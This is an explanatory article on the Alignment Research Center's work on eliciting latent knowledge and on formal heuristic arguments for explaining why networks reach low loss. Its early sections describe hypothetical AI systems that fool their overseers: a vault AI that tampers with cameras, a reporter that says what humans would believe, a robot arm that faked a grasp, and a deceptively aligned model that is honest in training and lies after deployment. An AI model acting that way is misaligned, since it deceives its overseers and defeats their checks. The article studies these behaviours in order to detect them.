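# The Alignment Research Center's heuristic-explanation agenda: explaining why neural networks achieve low loss

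## What problem led ARC to ask why a network gets low loss?

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist who had led alignment research at OpenAI, founded it. Since 2022 ARC has worked mostly on one project, which is to explain mathematically how a trained neural network's internal workings lead it to do well on its training data. It wants explanations that a computer can find and use, whether or not a human could read them. ARC hopes to use such an explanation to notice when a network keeps producing good-looking results for a different reason, such as having found a way to fool whoever is checking.

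A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers encoding an image or a text, applies layers of arithmetic controlled by the weights, and produces an output such as a prediction of the next word. Nobody picks the weights by hand. The developer runs the network on examples from some source, called the training distribution, and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. Gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats many times.

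After training, a network's loss is low, but nobody can say much about how the network achieves it. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6, which will solve a large share of a batch of randomly generated maths problems. No one can work out that share by analysing the network, so one has to run it and count the correct answers. For the same reason, no one can tell in advance which changes to the problems would make the model stop working.

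### The diamond in the vault

ARC came to this question from a different one, which *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) introduced with an imaginary building called the SmartVault. An AI runs the building's sensors and actuators to protect a diamond from thieves. The AI includes a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns to imitate the ratings, and the system searches for an action sequence whose predicted video scores well. The owner wanted an AI because most of these sequences are too complicated for them to follow, so they judge only the outcome.

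The owner judges a plan by what the cameras show. A plan that stops the thief and a plan that puts a picture of the diamond in front of the lens lead to the same video, so a search for plans that produce good videos may return either. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, recalled a small, actual case of this problem, in which OpenAI tried to train a robot arm to grasp a ball. The arm learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp on screen.

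A second camera at another angle would have solved the problem with the arm. Christiano and colleagues don't object to extra cameras, but they don't want safety to depend on them. A capable enough planner might evade any set of sensors, and an owner who has to keep adding sensors to guard against their own security system is already in a bad position.

There is some reason to hope for better, because the predictor has the missing information. If it correctly forecasts an undisturbed diamond on screen because someone will tamper with the camera, the tampering must be reflected somewhere in its computation. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting a model to report the information behind its predictions rather than what a human observer would believe.

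ARC also stated the problem a little more formally. An architecture $M_\theta$ has weights $\theta$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}(M_\theta)$, and an optimiser picks weights $\theta^*$ to make the loss small. A solution must supply a modified architecture that also answers questions, and a way to train it with about the same amount of computation. The new model must run about as fast as the old one and reach a similar loss. When asked a question, it must not give an answer $A$ that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer $A'$.

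The difficulty is in saying what it means for a model to "know" something, which *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* does not define. It gives some informal signs of knowledge. One sign, which anticipates ARC's later work, is that some feature of the model's computation tracks the fact in question, and the model gets a lower loss *because* it does. On this view, asking what a model knows partly means asking why its loss is low.

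### Two reporters, one loss

The obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, a "reporter", that shares its internal computation and answers questions in English. Researchers would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for humans to label with certainty, hoping that its answers will stay truthful on scenes nobody can follow.

To see how this could go wrong, Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the human both use Bayes nets to make inferences. A Bayes net is a graph of variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables above it. Inference means working out the likely values of unobserved variables. The two nets can have different variables. The predictor's might have one for every point in space, recording what is there, while the human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault"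 and "in a robber's pack".

An honest reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator, converts the predictor's net into the human's. It searches the points in space for the diamond and reports which of the human's categories the diamond's location falls under. Another reporter, the human simulator, could also get the training answers right. It would take only the actions and the video from the predictor, then work out what a person would conclude from watching.

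The humans label the training scenes correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss, which means the loss does not favour the honest one, the direct translator. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it copies them. Otherwise, their answers differ only when the vault's AI finds a plan that would deceive a person. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is fine.

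### Ruling out ideas on paper

ARC deals with this kind of problem by playing both sides of a game. A "builder" proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which the strategy produces a bad reporter. That world must be coherent but need not be likely. Nobody believes that real networks are tidy Bayes nets, for example, but one could be, and an honest reporter should still work if it were. The breaker does have to show a clear failure, in which the model gives a plainly wrong answer to a concrete question even though it has the information to answer correctly. On its website, ARC says it is unsatisfied with an algorithm if there is "any plausible story about how it eventually breaks down".

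The argument for this approach is that a method that works on human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. The approach is also quick, since a few people can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. ARC concedes that it may lead it to reject strategies that would work in practice because realistic networks happen to have some helpful structure.

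The 2021 report goes through a good number of strategies in this way. Several try to collect better data:

- Let a human operate the vault, try to fool other humans, and then label the result. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss it, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets a worse loss. But a reporter that reasons more thoroughly than the observer, with the same human picture of the world, checks all hundred and matches the labels. It still misses an attack that relies on physics no human knows.
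- Use AI assistants to extend human science until people understand what the predictor understands. This might take far more computation than training the predictor did, as gradient descent can find things that are expensive to put into human terms.
- Search directly for the Bayes net that would let humans predict best, and have them adopt it. The best net may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

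Other strategies add a penalty to the loss so that training prefers one reporter over another when their answers are equally good. One could penalise complexity, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model stays the same size as the predictor grows, while translation can become more complex, so for a big enough predictor the simulator is the simpler of the two. A penalty on computation time has a similar problem, though ARC thought it more promising.

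A more sophisticated approach is to penalise answers that don't fit together across many inputs. Suppose an innocent-looking action has a 49% chance of corrupting the camera, and the vault has a 1% chance of stopping the thief. A predictor that models these probabilities correctly forecasts a safe-looking diamond about half the time. A human who doesn't understand the action would assign a 1% chance each to tampering and a successful defence, so on seeing a safe-looking diamond they would consider the two equally likely. The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of cases and a safe diamond in about 25%, but almost never both. If the events were independent, they would occur together about 6% of the time. Training could penalise this anticorrelation, which is absent from the direct translator's answers, but a bad reporter could work out where the correlation would appear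 and change its answers to remove it.

Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that these counterexamples show that failure is possible in principle, not that it is likely. If they had needed to handle a dangerous model at short notice, they said, they would have trained a variety of reporters with a mixture of these penalties and taken a warning from any of them seriously. They thought it plausible that this would work in straightforward cases. Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%.

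### Examining the reasons

One idea in the report's appendices, examining the "reasons" for consistency, had no clear counterexample, partly because it was too vague to have one. It was probably the approach ARC was most excited about.

People expect answers about the world to be consistent. If the diamond is in the room after ten minutes, it is very probably there after eleven. Both reporters give consistent answers, but for different reasons. The predictor has some internal structure that makes diamonds stay put, and the direct translator reports it. The human simulator looks for a story that fits the video and would satisfy a person, so it selects answers that are consistent. If one could trace why the answers are consistent, one could tell the reporters apart. This might also expose a reporter that cheats more cleverly, because its consistency would come from reasoning about which answers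 training rewards.

The crudest way to give a reason for a pattern is to run the whole computation on many inputs and observe that the answers are consistent. The report calls this "just because". Sometimes a much shorter reason exists. If one neuron represents "diamond in the room at ten minutes", another represents "diamond in the room at eleven", and a large weight connects them, those three facts explain most of the pattern.

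Many penalties had already failed. Penalties for size and slowness, for example, favour the honest reporter only while the predictor is small. Looking at the reason for a reporter's answers was attractive because it distinguishes reporters by where their answers come from, and that difference should remain however large the predictor becomes. By November 2022, when Christiano published ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC had moved almost entirely to this approach.

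ARC also changed what it was trying to explain. In 2021 it wanted to explain why a reporter's answers were consistent with each other. A year later it wanted to explain a regularity in the predictor's own output, and the reporter largely no longer had a role.

### Two answers to "why"

One regularity is that the diamond appears to stay in the vault. This is an extremely specific pattern for a network to predict, because it involves millions of pixels and views from different cameras that agree from one moment to the next. Why does the network predict it?

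One answer is that the developer trained the network to match reality, and in reality diamonds look like that. Christiano calls this the "teleological explanation". It is true, but it can't help the vault's owner because it applies equally well to tampering. If someone puts a fake in front of the camera, the camera will show what looks like a diamond, so a network that predicts this is still matching reality.

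The other answer explains the pattern from the weights and the distribution of inputs alone. This should be possible because, once the weights are known, the training history adds nothing to an account of what the network computes. Christiano calls this the "mechanistic explanation". Two networks that make identical predictions can have quite different mechanistic explanations. A simple network might treat objects as basic and assume that they persist. A more elaborate one might simulate physics, in which case the diamond persists because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

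Nobody expects a proof that a diamond present in the simulated physics at time 0 is likely to still be there at time 1. ARC wanted something weaker called a heuristic argument, which is a step-by-step case for an estimate that further arguments may revise.

A mechanistic explanation lets one check whether the usual explanation still applies to a new input. In Christiano's example, a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and nothing changes on screen. Normally the picture stays the same because the light in both frames came off the same stable arrangement of atoms. This time it stays the same because the robber noted the diamond's appearance and built something to match. The usual explanation would not apply even if the copy matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms normally stay where they are because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here someone engineered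 an enormous disturbance to leave everything as it was.

Christiano even suggests that if a robber kept the diamond on camera for the *normal* reason, one could plausibly define that as not having stolen it.

Explaining low loss extends the same idea to a larger scale. A persistent diamond is one of many regularities that a network has to get right, and the loss measures how well it does on all of them together. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center described the hope that someone who understands why a model gets a low loss can also tell when it gets one "for the wrong reasons" on a particular input. Winer added that nobody has yet turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

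ARC wants this for deceptive alignment as well as for the vault. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well in training because that serves other goals, which it pursues later. Christiano imagined a network trained to predict videos that chooses its outputs to bring about as many paperclips as possible. During training it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After deployment it gives false answers to help a robot rebellion. No test of its answers in training would distinguish it from an honest predictor, but its internals might. In training, its answers vary because its beliefs about the videos vary, while its decision to be honest stays fixed; later, its answers vary with its strategy. In 2026 Christiano was still making the same argument, using a model that tells the truth only when it believes that it is in training. Someone who knew why its answers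 were accurate in training could predict that they would later become inaccurate.

In the comments under *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked what a successful explanation of a chess program would look like. Christiano replied that the word "trying" would never appear in it. Instead, one would use the explanation to estimate the program's chance of winning a given game, and the estimate would be lower for games the program was not trying to win.

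Another reader objected that a network's weights determine what it computes, but not which differences in the computation people should care about. This seems right, and the vault example avoids the problem only by relying on the data. People put together a training set in which the diamond really is safe, and the "normal reason" is whatever explains that set. This is feasible for stolen diamonds, but for something like manipulative advice, finding cases that are all certainly innocent may take most of the effort. In 2021, ARC responded by restricting itself to questions about plain facts, because it thought these might be enough to deploy AI safely.

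### The plan in late 2022

By December 2022 ARC had a plan in three steps, which Christiano set out in the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*:

1. Define "explanation" precisely, by making heuristic arguments formal.
2. Find explanations for the behaviours that matter, specific enough to separate a real diamond from a tampered camera.
3. Check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation.

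Christiano had some intuition for why the definition and the check should be possible, and he expected significant progress on both within six months. He had no simple account of why finding explanations should be possible, and he called this step the natural candidate for the main technical risk. It still did not get most of the effort, since it is hard to look for explanations before defining them. In November he had estimated that the definition and the check each took up about a third of ARC's research. A month later he wrote that finding explanations would take more like 30% of the effort than 70%.

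Christiano himself raised the objection that this plan might just hide the whole difficulty of alignment inside the task of finding explanations. His main reply was that finding explanations becomes a well-posed search problem once there is a definition and a way to check candidates, while work on alignment usually stalls earlier, at specifying what one wants. That is a real gain, though many well-posed search problems are hopeless. He also listed benefits that would remain if the search failed in the worst case. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside networks, would have a precise goal and a way to measure progress towards it, and the methods might still work on many real models.

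ARC's priorities have since shifted. In June 2026 Winer described detecting wrong reasons as optional and mostly set aside while ARC works on understanding why models get low loss.

### The people, and their odds

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. Besides its theoretical work, ARC started a project to test AI models for dangerous abilities, ARC Evals, which later became the separate organisation METR (METR, *Paul Christiano*). On April 16, 2024, the US Commerce Secretary named Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (Akin, *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute*, 2024). Jacob Hilton then led ARC as executive director. He has a doctorate in set theory and had worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning and interpretability (MATS, *Jacob Hilton*).

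Christiano returned as executive director in August 2026, and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. The next month Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and its safety and security committee.

On his return, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. ARC would have to find explanations automatically and efficiently for models trained on real-world data. It would also have to get estimates from those explanations that are good enough to answer questions no one can answer just by running the model and counting the results.

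The 10% figure depends on two bets. Christiano thought it very likely that everything a computation does has a good explanation, but he put the chance that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it by training at "still less than 50-50". He also saw a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and ARC's work is a backup for that case. Overall, he estimated that the next few years of the work might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the work is a bad bet, he expected a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

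## How can an uncertain argument be made precise?

The first step in ARC's plan was to define what counts as an explanation. A formal proof is one kind of explanation that a computer can check. Some researchers have proved that neural networks with one hidden layer resist small malicious changes to their inputs. Others have used computers to prove lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on algorithmic tasks. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) cite both results in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, but they think strong guarantees about interesting properties of large networks are out of reach. A compact proof may not exist, and if one does, it isn't clear that anyone could find it.

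Proof is demanding because it has to exclude every coincidence. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives the example of 15 balls bouncing around a frictionless pool table. The balls all start in the left half and move in random directions. If we treat them as independent, we can fairly easily calculate that each ball has almost exactly a 50% chance of being in either half after 20 seconds. But the same method would give completely wrong answers about a physical system in which complex life evolves, so proving that it works for some large system would in effect require proving that life rarely evolves there.

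Running the system many times and counting the outcomes requires no proof, but it doesn't explain why those outcomes occur. The count would be the same for a program deliberately scrambled to prevent analysis. ARC intended heuristic arguments to use the structure of a computation, as proofs do, without having to rule out every coincidence.

### The presumption of independence

Suppose one knows the averages of two quantities, $X$ and $Y$, but nothing about how they are related. The presumption of independence is to guess that

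$$\mathbb{E}[XY] = \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

until an argument shows a correlation. A correlation could make the true value higher or lower, and without more information there is no reason to expect one rather than the other. For two events, the rule is to multiply their probabilities. Mathematicians often reason this way, and Christiano and colleagues credit Terence Tao with stating the rule in essentially the same form. What they wanted to add was a version precise enough for a computer to apply.

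Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Among whole numbers close to $n$, about one in $\ln n$ is prime, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. Near one million, that is about one in 14. If the primality of $n$ and of $n+2$ were independent, about one number in $(\ln n)^2$ would start a twin pair, or one in 191 near a million. Adding up $1/(\ln n)^2$ for all $n$ up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs. (The 2022 paper uses a rougher formula, $N/(\ln N)^2$, which treats primes as equally rare all the way up to $N$ and gives only about 5,240.)

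The two events are in fact related. Every prime above 2 is odd, so if $n$ is prime then $n+2$ is odd as well, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. Under independence, $(2/3)^2 = 4/9$ of all pairs would contain no multiple of 3. But $n$ has to avoid two of the three possible remainders, which leaves only $1/3$ of the pairs, so the estimate has to be multiplied by $3/4$. For any odd prime $p$, the same reasoning gives a factor of

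$$\frac{1 - 2/p}{(1 - 1/p)^2}.$$

Here is how the estimate changes as one adds these arguments:

| Divisibility taken into account | Estimated twin pairs below one million |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250 |
| By 2 | 12,490 |
| By 2 and 3 | 9,370 |
| By 2, 3 and 5 | 8,780 |
| By 2, 3, 5 and 7 | 8,540 |
| By every prime | 8,250 |

Together, the corrections multiply the first estimate by about 1.32. The true count is 8,169, so the final estimate is off by about 1%.

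The first correction uses the fact that primes above 2 are odd. That fact is obviously relevant, but considering it alone makes the estimate much worse than considering nothing.

The estimated number of pairs grows without limit as the range grows. The presumption of independence therefore gives a probability of 1 to the twin prime conjecture, which states that there are infinitely many such pairs. Proving the conjecture is far harder. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie less than 70 million apart. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reduced this distance to 186 in September 2026, according to 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026), a Chinese technology report. The conjecture requires a distance of 2, so it was still open then.

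A probability of 1 means less here than it usually does. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, until someone points out that one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The probability covers only what Christiano and colleagues call chance. For example, the expected number of twin pairs between 10,000 and 10,100 is about one, but finding none or two would not be surprising. The method gives no probability that someone will notice a new relationship between the events.

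A less obvious example is Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Treating "is a sum of two $n$th powers" and "is an $n$th power" as independent properties of a number gives a 2.8% chance that a solution exists for $n = 4$ and a 0.14% chance for $n = 5$. For $n = 3$, the same assumption predicts infinitely many solutions, but only about three among numbers up to a million. There are none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time.

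The real reason is that an algebraic identity turns any solution for $n = 3$ into a larger one. With more work, one can show that every large solution comes from a smaller one in this way, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0. Mathematicians found this argument centuries before anyone proved the whole theorem.

Failures like this seem uncommon. Christiano and colleagues sampled from a Wikipedia list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that, for more than 75% of them, they could find an argument of this kind that convinced them. They warned against taking the figure too seriously. Without a formal definition of a valid argument, nobody can check how often an equally convincing argument could be made for a false statement.

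### An algorithm that takes arguments

A proof checker takes a statement and a supposed proof, and either accepts the proof or leaves the statement undecided. A heuristic estimator would take a formally specified quantity $Y$ and a set of arguments $\Pi = \{\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n\}$, and always return a numerical estimate of $Y$, written $G(Y \mid \Pi)$. It takes a set of arguments because no single argument determines $Y$. It doesn't look for arguments itself, so its estimate can only be as good as the arguments it receives.

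The 2024 paper illustrates this with a sum of 20 digits. Let $Y$ be the total of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. With no arguments, each digit is treated as equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so its expected value is 4.5 and the estimate for the total is 90. An argument $\pi_{101}$ that computes the first digit, 5, should raise the estimate to 90.5. The next digit is 4, which brings the estimate back to 90. Once all 20 digits have been computed, the estimate equals the exact total, 78.

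In 2022, Christiano and colleagues listed six properties that a good estimator should have:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a fixed number $c$ is $c$.
- **Linearity.** $G(aX + bY \mid \Pi) = a\,G(X \mid \Pi) + b\,G(Y \mid \Pi)$.
- **Respect for proofs.** Any proof that $Y \geq 0$ can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of $Y$ from being negative, whatever other arguments accompany it.
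- **Irrelevant arguments.** Adding an argument that has no bearing on $Y$ leaves the estimate unchanged.
- **Repetition and order.** Repeating or rearranging the arguments also leaves it unchanged.
- **Presumption of independence.** If nothing in $\Pi$ suggests that $X$ and $Y$ are related, then $G(XY \mid \Pi) = G(X \mid \Pi)\,G(Y \mid \Pi)$.

The properties about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, since nobody has defined "irrelevant" or "related" for this purpose.

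Even simple estimators break these rules. One such estimator accepts proofs of upper and lower bounds and guesses the midpoint. Let $A$ and $B$ each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. A sensible guess for $AB$ is $1/4$, but this estimator returns $1/2$ because one can prove only that $AB$ lies between 0 and 1. It also returns $1/2$ for $A(1-B)$, $(1-A)B$ and $(1-A)(1-B)$. These four products always add up to 1, but the estimates add up to 2, which violates linearity.

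In 2022 the authors knew of no estimator with all six properties. Neyman's 2024 doctoral thesis gives a partial solution for Boolean circuits, which are computations built from operations such as AND and OR. Its algorithm lists every constraint that linearity and respect for proofs place on the estimates, then uses linear programming to find values that satisfy them. But the estimates change when someone adds an uninformative argument.

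The definition is also too broad, because it counts an algorithm that just tries random inputs as a heuristic estimator. ARC wanted what it calls deductive estimators, though it couldn't define the term formally. Suppose one wants the sum of $f(x)$ over $2^{256}$ inputs, and a thousand random inputs all give 7. Sampling would suggest that the average is about 7. A deductive estimator would only correct its estimates for those thousand terms, which hardly changes the total, because the values don't explain what about $f$ produces them. Banning randomness wouldn't rule out sampling, since a fixed list of random-looking inputs works just as well.

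Logical induction, an earlier method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements (Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016), also learns from experience. It would give more weight to arguments like the one for twin primes after many of them had succeeded. ARC wanted an algorithm that could identify such an argument as good straight away.

### Maximum entropy as an alternative

Often one knows only some of the correlations between quantities. ARC's candidate, cumulant propagation, carries means, covariances and higher-order statistics through a computation and sets any it doesn't track to zero. It has all the properties above except respect for proofs.

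To see how it fails, suppose that $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ each have mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is 0.9, as is that of $Y$ and $Z$, but the covariance of $X$ and $Z$ is unknown. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(X - 2Y + Z)^2] = -1.2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X, Z).$$

Setting the unknown covariance to zero gives $-1.2$, but the average of a square can't be negative.

The principle of maximum entropy gives a better answer here. Under this principle, one chooses the most uncertain probability distribution that fits the known facts. If one knows only how each variable behaves separately, that distribution treats the variables as independent, so the principle is a natural way to extend the presumption of independence. In this example, it sets the missing covariance to $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and the average of the square becomes 0.42. Christiano and colleagues think this is quite likely the right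 guess.

They had two reasons not to adopt the maximum entropy principle in general. One is that a distribution with maximum entropy may not exist. Suppose we know that a variable has variance 1 and an unusually large average fourth power. A bell curve with a tiny added chance of an enormous value fits both facts. As that chance shrinks and the value grows, the entropy approaches that of the plain bell curve without reaching it, and the average sixth power grows without limit. The principle therefore gives no usable estimate of the average sixth power.

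The other reason is that the answer can be hard to compute. Suppose there are six variables, and we know the joint distribution of every set of five but not of all six. A maximum-entropy distribution exists, but the authors knew of no way to approximate what it implies in polynomial time, meaning in a running time that stays manageable as the problem grows. Neither reason shows that maximum entropy is wrong in the cases where it gives an answer. But ARC needs a rule that it can apply to a large network, so it looked for an approximation that is easy to compute and still has the properties it wants.

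### Misleading with true statements

Someone who chooses which true facts to present can mislead even a good estimator. In the example with square roots, they could present only the digits that are 5 or higher. Each would push the estimate further above 90, even though the true total is 78.

The errors can be very large. For example, a sum of a million terms, each either $+0.001$ or $-0.001$ with no apparent pattern, will typically be within 1 or 2 of zero. But someone who presents only the positive terms can push the estimate to about 500, and it stays far off until the estimator has been given a large fraction of the terms.

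Christiano and colleagues considered whether more arguments would eventually correct such errors. For some infinite sums they never do. Consider

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{f(n)}{n^{2/3}},$$

where each $f(n)$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and behaves like a coin flip. The sum is almost certainly finite, but the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. However many terms the estimator has already seen, someone can still pick others that push the estimate as far as they like in either direction.

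A debate between two people who want opposite answers doesn't solve the problem. Suppose $f(n)$ is instead 2 for a third of the numbers and $-1$ for the rest, so that it still averages zero. The debaters take turns revealing one term. The one arguing for a high total can reveal a 2 each time, while the opponent can only reveal a $-1$. The $-1$s are twice as common, so the opponent's terms carry somewhat more weight, but not enough to offset the 2s, and the estimate goes to infinity even though the true sum is finite.

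Proving bounds on the answer doesn't help either. One specially constructed quantity provably lies between $-1$ and 1, but selected arguments can move its estimate back and forth between nearly $-1$ and nearly 1 forever.

A person in this situation would ask who picked the evidence and why. A heuristic estimator can't do this because it receives the arguments without any information about how they were selected. The authors concluded that its output is a reasonable belief only if the arguments weren't cherry-picked. Their counterexamples all involve badly behaved quantities. If cherry-picking also caused trouble for ordinary quantities, they wrote, it would "call into question the entire project of formalizing heuristic arguments".

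Cherry-picked arguments could be a practical problem for ARC, because it hopes to find explanations by automated search, possibly with gradient descent. A search for arguments that make a network's estimated loss as low as possible would tend to select one-sided arguments, as a dishonest debater would. In 2024 Christiano and colleagues suggested penalising an argument for each computation it contains, which would favour a short explanation over a long list of selected terms. They noted that this would not stop cherry-picked arguments from skewing an estimator's output, but would help in the search for good arguments.

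### The main open problem

The 2022 paper calls for an estimator that accepts intuitively valid uses of the presumption of independence without also accepting spurious arguments. "Spurious" is hard to define, but in many cases, such as the number of twin primes, any large revision to the estimate would astonish experts. An argument that changes the estimate a lot in such a case is probably spurious.

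Let $\mu$ be the answer that a convincing informal argument gives for a quantity $X$. Christiano and colleagues require that one can write the informal argument as a formal argument $\pi$ such that

$$G(X \mid \pi_1, \ldots, \pi_n) \approx \mu$$

for every set of arguments that includes $\pi$. The other arguments may come from someone who is trying to mislead, so a good argument must keep its effect in bad company.

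How much new arguments can be allowed to change an estimate depends on the problem. The paper gives the example of SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Treating the output bits as independent gives about a 63% chance that some 256-bit input produces all zeros. It's easy to find arguments that change such an estimate by around $2^{-256}$, but finding one that changes it by $2^{-128}$ would be a major discovery in code-breaking.

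A designer could cheat by building the expected answers into the estimator. ARC therefore planned to test proposals on a large private set of examples that the designers had not seen.

The nearest thing to a solution in number theory is the Cramér model, which replaces the primes with a random set that includes each number $n$ with probability $1/\ln n$. The model underestimates the number of twin primes because it ignores divisibility. Adding known facts about the primes could fix this, but people free to add any fact they like can make the model support any conclusion. Mathematicians currently use judgement to decide which facts are fair to include, but an estimator would need a rule for choosing them.

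ARC suggested starting with Boolean circuits, where the task is to estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs. If one argument proves that the output is 1 only when $k$ intermediate values are all 1, and each value looks like an independent coin flip, the estimate should be $2^{-k}$. If another argument proves that two of those values are almost always equal, the estimate should double. ARC could not write down an estimator that handled even arguments of this type coherently.

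### Unpredictable errors

Many unnatural estimators satisfy both linearity and respect for proofs, so ARC looked for another property that would rule some of them out. It chose the requirement that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. ARC did most of this work in 2023 and published it in October 2024.

The idea comes from Bayesian reasoning. If you expect tomorrow's evidence to raise your estimate, you should raise it today, so on average your future estimate should equal your present one. For a heuristic estimator, Christiano and colleagues call the corresponding property *iterated estimation*. For any smaller set of arguments $\Pi'$ contained in a larger set $\Pi$,

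$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

In the square-root example, an estimator given only the first digit estimates the total as 90.5. Its prediction of the estimate it will produce after it receives the second digit should also be 90.5.

A more demanding property, *error orthogonality*, requires that one can't predict the error from the estimate of any other quantity $X$ either:

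$$G\big((Y - G(Y \mid \Pi)) \cdot G(X \mid \Pi_1) \mid \Pi_2\big) = 0,$$

where $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ are both contained in $\Pi$. If this failed, one could improve the estimate of $Y$ by adding some multiple of the estimate of $X$.

The restriction on $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ is necessary because errors that someone with more information could predict are not a fault in the estimates. Let $X$ be the first digit, and suppose the inner estimates use no arguments while the outer one uses the fact that the first digit is 5. The inner estimates are 90 for the total and 4.5 for the digit, while the outer estimate of the total is 90.5. The expression comes to $0.5 \times 4.5 = 2.25$, even though none of the estimates is faulty.

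Both properties require the estimator to estimate its own output, which causes two problems. An estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by recognising expressions of the form $G(Y \mid \Pi)$ and returning the required answer as a special case. The properties also give little help in designing an estimator, because even the simplest equation derived from them contains the estimator's own code.

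The authors therefore tried a version called *accuracy*, which replaces the outer estimate with an ordinary average over a chosen distribution $D$ of expressions. An estimator is accurate with respect to a predictor $X$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim D}\big[(Y - G(Y \mid \Pi))\,X\big] = 0.$$

If $X$ is the constant 1, this means that the errors average to zero. If $X$ is the estimate itself, the errors must be uncorrelated with the estimate, a property called self-accuracy. For example, let $Y = 2c_1 + 3c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The estimate $3c_2$ passes both tests. But it isn't accurate with respect to $c_1$, since the error is $2c_1$ and adding $2c_1$ to the estimate would remove it.

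Accuracy seemed to offer a way to combine arguments. If each argument leads to its own estimate, linear regression can find the weighted sum of these estimates with the smallest average squared error. This sum is self-accurate and accurate with respect to each of the estimates.

### Where accuracy ran into trouble

The first test was to estimate the average product of $n$ variables with a joint normal distribution and mean zero. To calculate it exactly, one splits the variables into pairs, multiplies the covariances of the pairs, and adds up the results for every possible pairing. There are three pairings for four variables, but 654,729,075 for 20.

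An argument in this setting is a partial sum over some of the pairings. Some very large partial sums take little computation. For instance, dividing the variables into groups of four and allowing only pairings within groups makes the sum a product of short sums.

Combining two partial sums by regression requires knowing how strongly they are correlated, which depends on how many pairings they share. Christiano and colleagues proved that computing this correlation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. Their proof turns any such formula into two partial sums that share exactly one pairing for each way of making it true. So no efficient algorithm can merge partial sums exactly by weighted sum, unless such counting problems are much easier than experts believe. The researchers also conjectured that no other efficient method merges them accurately.

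They also tried an approximate method, which draws random pairings from one partial sum and checks how many also appear in the other. It works well unless the arguments are nearly redundant. For example, if two huge sets of pairings differ by only one, it can take exponentially long.

The second test used the permanent of a square matrix. Each way of picking one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the picked entries. The permanent is the sum of these products. For the matrix with rows $(4, 2)$ and $(2, 1)$, it is $4 \times 1 + 2 \times 2 = 8$.

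Different uses of the presumption of independence give different estimates. If one picks an entry from each row but ignores whether they share a column, the estimate for this matrix is 9. Picking from each column and ignoring the rows also gives 9. Ignoring both gives 10.125. There is a natural way to combine these:

$$\frac{\text{row estimate} \times \text{column estimate}}{\text{estimate ignoring both}} = \frac{9 \times 9}{10.125} = 8.$$

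The method starts from the crudest estimate, then corrects once for the rows and once for the columns. Here the answer is exact because the rows are multiples of each other, which isn't true of most matrices.

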